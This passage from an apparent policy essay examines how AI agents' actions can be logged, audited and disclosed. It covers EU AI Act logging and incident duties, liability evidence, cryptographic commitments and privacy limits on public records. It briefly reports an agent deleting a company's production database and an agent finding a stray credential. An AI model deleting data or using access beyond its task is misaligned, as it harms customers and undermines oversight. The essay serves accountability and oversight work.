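Their evidence that better records add little delay is more direct. They describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of the decision. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it only partly recorded who was responsible, because it captured the component that acted and not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

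Investigators can sometimes recover part of that chain without logs. Nian and colleagues report a method that hides statistical marks in the text each agent writes. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words). In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, its agent-level attribution score was only 22% to 24%, too low to justify blaming anyone.

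Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is true if accountability means reconstructing what happened and why, but the law can hold a company responsible without that reconstruction. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about fares. The passenger had a screenshot, and nobody had to explain how the chatbot produced the answer. Detailed records matter more when a court has to decide whether someone was careless, or which of several companies caused the harm.

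### Logging and reporting under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems used for certain purposes, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that maintains a booking company's software would probably fall into neither group, so these duties would not have helped PocketOS's customers.

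The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It specifies purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but mostly not what they must contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). A system could therefore comply without recording what an auditor needs to test a particular promise.

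The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) and *Article 26* (European Commission) require both to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless data protection or other law sets a different period.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act generally exempts systems that were on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Operators update agents often, so whether an older agent stays exempt will often depend on which updates count as significant.

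The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report within 15 days of when they or the deployer learn of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, a provider must not change the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause. This rule is particularly useful for agents, because a quick update could destroy the best evidence.

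The amendments did not postpone Article 73, which took effect on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission.

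Very little of this information goes to the public:

| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Provider or deployer | Authorities that request them |
| Reports of serious incidents | Provider | National authorities, which inform the Commission |
| Notice that an AI system is helping to make a decision about someone | Deployer | That person |
| Registration of many high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | The public, with exceptions |
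| Decisions about breaches that the AI Office handles | AI Office | The public, including names and penalties |

A buyer could learn from these sources that a system exists and that the AI Office has fined its provider, but not how often the system fails. The duty to publish decisions is also limited, because the AI Office mainly handles systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities would handle a product like Cursor when it runs on Anthropic's model.

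A company might also lawfully delete the relevant logs after six months, even though the amendments let the AI Office impose a fine up to five years after a breach.

Zhang argues that the Act overlooks people who run agents on their own computers, because it assumes that a central provider controls the log. Zhang wants each person to have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what agents did on that person's hardware. This right would help a user challenge an agent's supplier but would not give a stranger access to the record.

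### Evidence in liability cases

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give victims stronger rights. It treats software as a product, so it can apply to an agent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by that date.

Suppose an agent deletes someone's family photographs. If the owner shows that a claim against the agent's manufacturer is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

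A manufacturer that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, so the rule could reward poor record keeping. Article 10 partly corrects this because a court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The directive would not have helped the rental firms that used PocketOS. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. It also makes manufacturers liable, not businesses that merely use an agent. The rental firms would have to rely on their contracts or on national negligence law.

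US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 12, but parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant records from each other. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if irreplaceable electronic evidence is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it for a lawsuit. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable, or even decide the case against that party. The duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a party should expect a lawsuit, so it doesn't require an operator to create detailed logs beforehand.

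Some US rules require companies to report incidents, such as the federal order that covers self-driving car crashes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of the incidents, with names removed.

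### Can publicity act as a punishment?

Publicity can deter bad conduct even without a court. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied the US workplace safety agency, which began issuing press releases about employers fined above a threshold. Johnson compared the effects of fines just above and just below it. One press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 more inspections would have.

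The agency had already reached a verdict when it named an employer, explained the violation and stated the fine. A public history of an agent usually contains traces or scores, and readers have to work out for themselves whether anyone did something wrong.

Publishing scores has a less certain effect. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found a similar fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and traced it to the end of a large salmonella outbreak.

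An agent's public record can also direct blame at the agent. On ERC-8004's registries, a bad score belongs to a numbered agent, not to its operator. In Air Canada's case, the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, similarly, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. A record is more useful for accountability if each entry names the organisation that would have to pay.

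Blame can fall on a junior employee instead. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people with limited control over an automated system get blamed when it fails. The log in the email case shows one employee's name next to the confirmation, but not who designed the approval screen or how many confirmations that employee had to click through that day.

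Operators who expect hostile readers also have a reason to log defensively. They could use vague descriptions, move risky work to channels they don't record, or collect broad approvals so that every action appears authorised. Required fields make vague entries harder and an independent gateway makes omissions harder, but neither would stop an operator from asking staff to approve everything.

A published record deters nobody if no one reads it. Website owners have a strong reason to search Certificate Transparency logs for false certificates in their names, but few people have a reason to read thousands of records of an agent's routine tasks. Even private logs may be hard to use. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most medium-sized companies have retention policies, but many cannot prove that the policies cover the right AI systems or that anyone knows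 how to retrieve the logs.

### Access for authorised parties

The main alternative is to keep the full records private and let only authorised parties, such as regulators, courts and appointed auditors, inspect them. These parties can see customers' names and trade secrets that an operator could not publish. They also have the time and expertise to interpret the records, and some can impose penalties.

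Aviation combines private evidence with public findings. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the board publishes its accident reports and relevant parts of the transcripts. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which keeps the effort to learn from an accident separate from the decision about who pays for it. Pilots can also report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. Prompt reporting can protect them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. These protections reduce the incentive to hide mistakes.

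When access is restricted, outsiders cannot tell whether the authorised party looked carefully or did anything. An understaffed regulator might leave incident reports unread, and an auditor paid by the operator might choose an easy claim to test. Victims may also never learn that a useful record exists.

Operators could reduce this problem by publicly describing their records without releasing them. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" that lists which actions, approvals and policies a system's records cover, how the operator protects the records, and what happens if logs are missing. Zhao suggests that buyers ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain the records behind a vendor's claim.

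In the email case, the firm could publish the rewritten claim, the three records' authors, a hash of each record, and the auditor's verdict. The public would learn that the firm had broken its own policy, but would not see any client's documents. If a client later sued, a court could obtain the records, compare them with the hashes, and check whether the auditor's verdict was right.

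## What can be published without exposing the people an agent deals with?

The hashes in the email case would keep the firm's documents private only if nobody could guess the documents' contents. A full performance history is harder to publish safely because nearly every entry also describes someone else's affairs.

A complete public trace of the PocketOS deletion could have exposed the bookings of the rental firms' customers, including the names of passengers in someone else's booking who may never have known that an agent was involved. It might also have revealed a weakness in Railway's access controls before Railway could fix it, and it would have shown attackers where PocketOS kept its credentials. Other operators' traces could reveal prices, client lists, or the instructions that make their agent better than a rival's.

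An operator can hide the contents of each entry and publish only the time, the amount paid and the outcome, but these details may still identify people.

### Times, amounts and wallets

Suppose an agent pays an online pharmacy $41.80 at 14:03 on 6 May from a wallet on a public blockchain. A wallet is an account identified by a cryptographic key instead of a name. The pharmacy knows who placed the order, so it can link that person to the wallet and look up the wallet's other payments, including any to a clinic or a debt adviser.

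A few such details are usually enough to single someone out. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, without their names. They could single out 90% of the people from the shop and day of four purchases, and knowing the rough price made it easier still.

*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013) measured a similar effect on Bitcoin's blockchain. Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to learn some of those services' addresses. They then grouped the addresses that one party seemed to control, which let them name the owners of nearly two million. Most of these belonged to services rather than individuals, but an exchange often knows who its customers are, and a court can order it to identify them.

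Hiding payments cryptographically helps less than one might expect. The currency Zcash has a pool in which zero-knowledge proofs conceal who paid whom and how much. In *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (2018), George Kappos and colleagues matched coins entering the pool with coins leaving it, not by breaking the cryptography but by recognising patterns in how people used it. This left users with a 69% smaller set of transactions to hide among.

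Agents may be even easier to recognise, because their payments are so small that an agent could make hundreds a day. Together, these payments would show what its owner does and when. An operator could publish the week of each payment instead of the minute, and a price range instead of the exact price. But readers need exact payment details to check that a rating came from a real customer, and most ratings on ERC-8004's registries lack that evidence.

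### Hashes that anyone can reverse

Replacing a name with its hash doesn't hide it if there are few possible names. In 2014, New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips with hashes in place of the licence numbers. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan hashed every possible number, compared the results with the records, and showed that anyone could identify the driver of every trip with less than two hours' work. Hashing doesn't protect phone numbers either, because a modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers in seconds.

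A salted commitment prevents this, as the random secrets do for Foresight Arena's forecasts. The operator publishes a hash of the value together with a long random number, called a salt:

C = H(value ‖ salt)

Someone who doesn't know the 256-bit salt would have to try 2<sup>256</sup> salts for each value they guessed. The operator opens the commitment by revealing the value and the salt.

Every entry needs its own salt, or a reader who opens one entry can test guesses about the others. In a Merkle tree, the inclusion proof for event 5 includes h6, the hash of event 6. If event 6 has no salt and its other details are predictable, the reader can check whether it was, say, a rejected loan application by hashing that guess and comparing the result with h6.

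The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* hashes the plain contents of each event without adding a random number (a salt), and its strict format makes the exact bytes easier to guess. Adding a salt to each event would solve the problem.

### Opening some entries and not others

The Flight Recorder does allow selective disclosure, which means revealing chosen entries of a committed record while the others stay hidden. It uses a hierarchy of keys:

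1. The operator keeps one master secret.
2. For each epoch t, the recorder derives an epoch key from the master secret: K<sub>t</sub> = HKDF(master, epoch<sub>t</sub>).
3. For each event i in that epoch, it derives an event key from the epoch key: k<sub>t,i</sub> = HKDF(K<sub>t</sub>, event<sub>i</sub>).
4. It encrypts the event's contents with the event key and stores them off the blockchain.
5. To open one event, the operator gives an auditor the encrypted contents, the event key, the short record and the Merkle proof.
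6. The auditor decrypts the contents, checks their hash against the record, and follows the proof to the published root.

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. An auditor who has the keys to three of a thousand events therefore can't open the other 997.

But anyone with an epoch key can derive every event key below it. If a court investigating one event orders the operator to hand over the epoch key, the operator's opponent can read all 100 events in that epoch, including those of unrelated customers. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme protects privacy in a cooperative audit but not against such an order.

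The same key hierarchy makes events hard to erase. Deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event while the operator can derive the key again from the epoch key or the master secret. Destroying those would also make other customers' events unreadable, unless the operator first re-encrypted them under new keys. Giving each event an independent random key would avoid both problems. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 events would take up only 3.2 megabytes.

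The short records also show the tool's name and the time in readable form. An auditor who received the record of an unopened event might learn that the agent used a prescription service at 09:12.

With Sello's receipts, the agent's owner decides what to disclose, because only the owner can decrypt them. But Figuera points out that the readable part of each receipt in the public log shows which service signed it and the label derived from the agent's access token. If a fertility clinic signed the receipt, everyone can see that somebody's agent contacted it.

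Anyone who has the token can compute the label and find all the receipts that carry it. Every service the agent contacts receives the token, so the clinic could see which other services the agent had used. An owner could prevent this by giving the agent a different token for each service.

Figuera also suggests encrypting each receipt to a second key held by a regulator, who could then read it without the owner's help. Nobody has built this version. The regulator's key would be a valuable target, because anyone who stole it could read the receipts of every agent in the scheme. Public storage also creates a long-term risk, because anyone can copy the encrypted receipts now and read them if the encryption is later broken. Sello relies on an elliptic-curve method that a large quantum computer could break.

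### Proving a total without showing the jobs

Letting an operator choose which entries to open protects customers' privacy, but it also lets the operator hide failures. Suppose an agent has done 1,000 jobs and failed at 30. Its operator could show a buyer 50 successes, each with a valid key and Merkle proof, without revealing any of the failures. The buyer could insist on seeing all 1,000 entries, but that would expose the agent's other customers.

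A zero-knowledge proof over the whole record avoids most of this conflict. For each job i, let o<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the job succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let r<sub>i</sub> be a random salt. The operator commits to each outcome with c<sub>i</sub> = H(o<sub>i</sub> ‖ r<sub>i</sub>) and publishes the Merkle root of all 1,000 commitments. Later it proves that it knows outcomes and salts for which:

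- the 1,000 commitments, in order, produce the published root
- every outcome is either 0 or 1
- the outcomes add up to at least 970

The first condition prevents the operator from leaving out failures, because removing or changing any commitment would change the root. The second prevents the operator from counting one job as 500 successes. A buyer who checks the proof learns that at least 970 of the 1,000 jobs succeeded, but not which ones.

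To make the proof, the operator runs a public program on its private data, and proving software produces a short certificate that the program ran correctly. The amount of computation depends mainly on the hash function. A tree of 1,000 outcomes needs about 2,000 hashes. With Poseidon, a hash function designed for these proofs, that takes roughly half a million basic arithmetic checks, which a laptop can prove in seconds. SHA-256, which the Flight Recorder uses, needs more than a hundred times as many, but this is still practical with better hardware. According to the Ethereum Foundation, by the end of 2025 general-purpose software could prove 99% of Ethereum's blocks in under ten seconds each on a cluster of graphics cards.

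A buyer can check a compact proof on an ordinary computer in milliseconds. Checking it on a blockchain takes about 250,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. At the prices the Flight Recorder's designers assumed, this would cost about $19 on Ethereum and less than a cent on a layer-2 network.

Mistakes in the program may be a bigger obstacle than the price. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos et al., 2024) catalogued 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use such proofs. If the programmer forgot to require that each outcome be 0 or 1, a dishonest operator could produce a valid proof of a false total.

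The Flight Recorder paper lists zero-knowledge proofs about individual events as future work. Such proofs would hide more from an auditor but would not address selective reporting.

An operator could still record a failure as a success or leave a job out of the tree. The program could guard against false records by requiring each customer's signature on the outcome. Buyers could help detect missing jobs by comparing the total with an outside count, such as the number of escrow contracts that named the agent. The operator must also anchor the commitments as the work proceeds, because otherwise it could later build a new tree from 1,000 jobs of its choice.

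### When totals give an entry away

If an operator publishes 970 successes in 1,000 jobs on Monday and 970 in 1,001 on Tuesday, the new job must have failed. Anyone who knows which customer hired the agent on Tuesday can tell that the customer's job failed, even though each proof revealed only the totals.

Saying "at least 970" hides a job's result only if the operator doesn't always publish the highest number it can prove. Waiting for, say, 100 new jobs before updating the figure is safer, but a customer responsible for 99 of them could still work out the result of the other one.

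An operator can also add random noise to each total, a method called differential privacy. With the standard kind of noise and an average error of two jobs, changing one job from success to failure changes the probability of any published total by a factor of at most 1.65. An error of two jobs in 1,000 hardly matters to a buyer. But the protection weakens with each release, and after ten releases with fresh noise the factor could reach 1.65<sup>10</sup>, or about 150. The operator would also have to prove that it drew the noise honestly, because otherwise it could keep redrawing until the noise made its record look better.

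Adding noise to published counts works badly for rare disasters. A buyer with a live database wants to know whether the agent has deleted a database in 1,000 jobs, and an average error of two would hide the answer. The buyer most needs to see a single entry, which the customer who suffered the deletion may want kept private.

### Erasure and permanent ledgers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long organisations can keep information about identifiable people, and often gives those people a right to have it erased. Public blockchains are designed to prevent erasure. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the rental firms' customers could rely on it, but PocketOS could not use it to protect its trade secrets.

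The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* notes that very little changed between the two versions. The guidelines show how the authorities interpret the law, but are not law themselves.

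The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) reject technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. An organisation should put personal data on a blockchain only if it has an effective way to prevent later identification or needs to keep the data for as long as the blockchain exists. A wallet address counts as personal data if someone can link it to an identifiable person.

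The authorities assess each way of disguising personal data on a blockchain separately:

| What goes on the blockchain | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Strongly discouraged |
| Encrypted data | Still personal data, and the encryption will eventually fail if the ledger is permanent |
| A hash without a salt or key | Generally not enough protection on a public blockchain |
| A hash with a secret salt or key | Still personal data, but nobody should be able to link it to a person after the secret is gone |
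| A perfectly hiding commitment | Useless to anyone after the operator deletes the data and the secret |

A perfectly hiding commitment could have come from any value, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal the right one. But someone with enough computing power could open it to a different value. If the underlying mathematics fails, customers' secrets stay safe, but the operator can rewrite the performance history.

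An operator can avoid most of these problems by publishing only a Merkle root of salted commitments. If a customer asks for erasure, the operator deletes the contents, the salt and any keys, and the root reveals nothing about what was deleted. But nobody can then open that entry or include it in a new total. The operator could instead commit to the outcome and the personal details separately, each with its own salt, and delete only the details. Failures would still count, and a dishonest operator could not use erasure requests as an excuse to remove them from the record. The GDPR also allows an organisation to refuse erasure when it needs the data for a legal claim or a legal duty, such as a duty to keep logs.

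ERC-8004's ratings look much harder to reconcile with the guidelines. The registry permanently shows each reviewer's address, even after the reviewer withdraws a rating, and some reviewers are presumably private individuals. Asking reviewers for consent would not help, because they must be able to withdraw it, and the EDPB advises against relying on consent where a blockchain offers no way to delete the parties' data.

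The EDPB also tells organisations to prefer permissioned blockchains unless they have documented reasons not to. Some respondents to its consultation complained that this amounts to a ban on public ones. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) classed that complaint as unrelated to the substance of the guidelines, and defended its preference by saying that permissioned blockchains make it easier to decide who is responsible for what. The guidelines do allow public blockchains where the purpose requires public access. Supporters of public histories could argue that their purpose does, but they would have to explain why a root alone is not enough.

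### The Court's ruling on coded data

Operators often replace names with codes and keep the list that links the two. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the EU's highest court considered whether coded data is still personal. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could link the codes to names.

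The Court held that whether coded data is personal can depend on who holds it. It may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people, even by combining it with other information. But it becomes personal if that recipient passes it to someone who does have such means. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, which the courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

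The ruling helps an operator that gives coded logs to a single auditor, but does little for one that publishes them, because some member of the public can usually recognise a customer, as the pharmacy could from the payment of $41.80. The Court also held that when the Board collected people's comments, it had to tell them who would receive the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. An operator should therefore tell customers at the start that auditors may see entries about them.

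These rules may still change. In October, the Council of the EU announced its position on a wider reform in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, and that negotiations will follow. The EDPB is also revising its test for anonymous data. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the draft adds a check for re-identification by inference. This check could affect an operator whose successive totals reveal how one customer's job went.

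### Restricted, delayed and confidential release

An operator that can't publish its entries safely can restrict who sees them, wait before releasing them, or report problems through a body that removes the names.

| Method | What it protects well | Where it fails | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Personal details and trade secrets | A recipient leaks them | Published totals and hashes |
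| Delayed release | Security weaknesses and trading strategies | Personal details stay sensitive | The entries, but late |
| Confidential reporting | The person who reports | Readers recognise a well-known incident | Very little |

Tiered access would give each group only the information it needs. The public might see proven totals, an insurer might see coded traces, and a court might see names.

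Delaying publication works for information that becomes less useful to others over time. In the US corporate bond market, the regulator FINRA at first reports the largest trades in investment-grade bonds only as above $5 million, and releases the exact sizes six months later. A trading agent's record could follow the same pattern, with a hash published on the day of the trades so that readers can later check that nobody has edited the record. Delay may not protect a medical diagnosis, which could be just as sensitive six months later.

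Confidential reporting is meant to bring out mistakes that nobody would otherwise admit. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Each report has a detachable strip with the pilot's name. Analysts may call the pilot for details, and then NASA returns the strip and keeps no record of who sent the report. The pilot can later use the strip to show the FAA that they reported within ten days, the deadline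 for protection from a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Denmark offers some evidence that this approach increases reporting. In 2001 it passed a law that made incident reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), found that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 a year. Much of the increase came from kinds of incident that nobody had reported before. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other roughly tripled. The law also introduced fines for failing to report, so the increase can't be attributed to confidentiality alone.

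People may also doubt a promise of confidentiality. In *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions* (2000), Anthony Ong and David Weiss asked students who had cheated whether they had done so. About three quarters admitted it when their answers were anonymous, but only a quarter did when the researchers knew their names and promised to keep them secret. However, an analyst can't call an anonymous reporter to ask what happened.

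A scheme for agents could collect reports of near misses that never reach a public record. An engineer whose agent found a stray token, but stopped before using it, could warn other firms without naming their employer. The scheme would need to offer a different incentive from NASA's, because an operator may fear losing customers more than a regulator's penalty. It also couldn't produce a failure rate. NASA warns that its own reports don't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.
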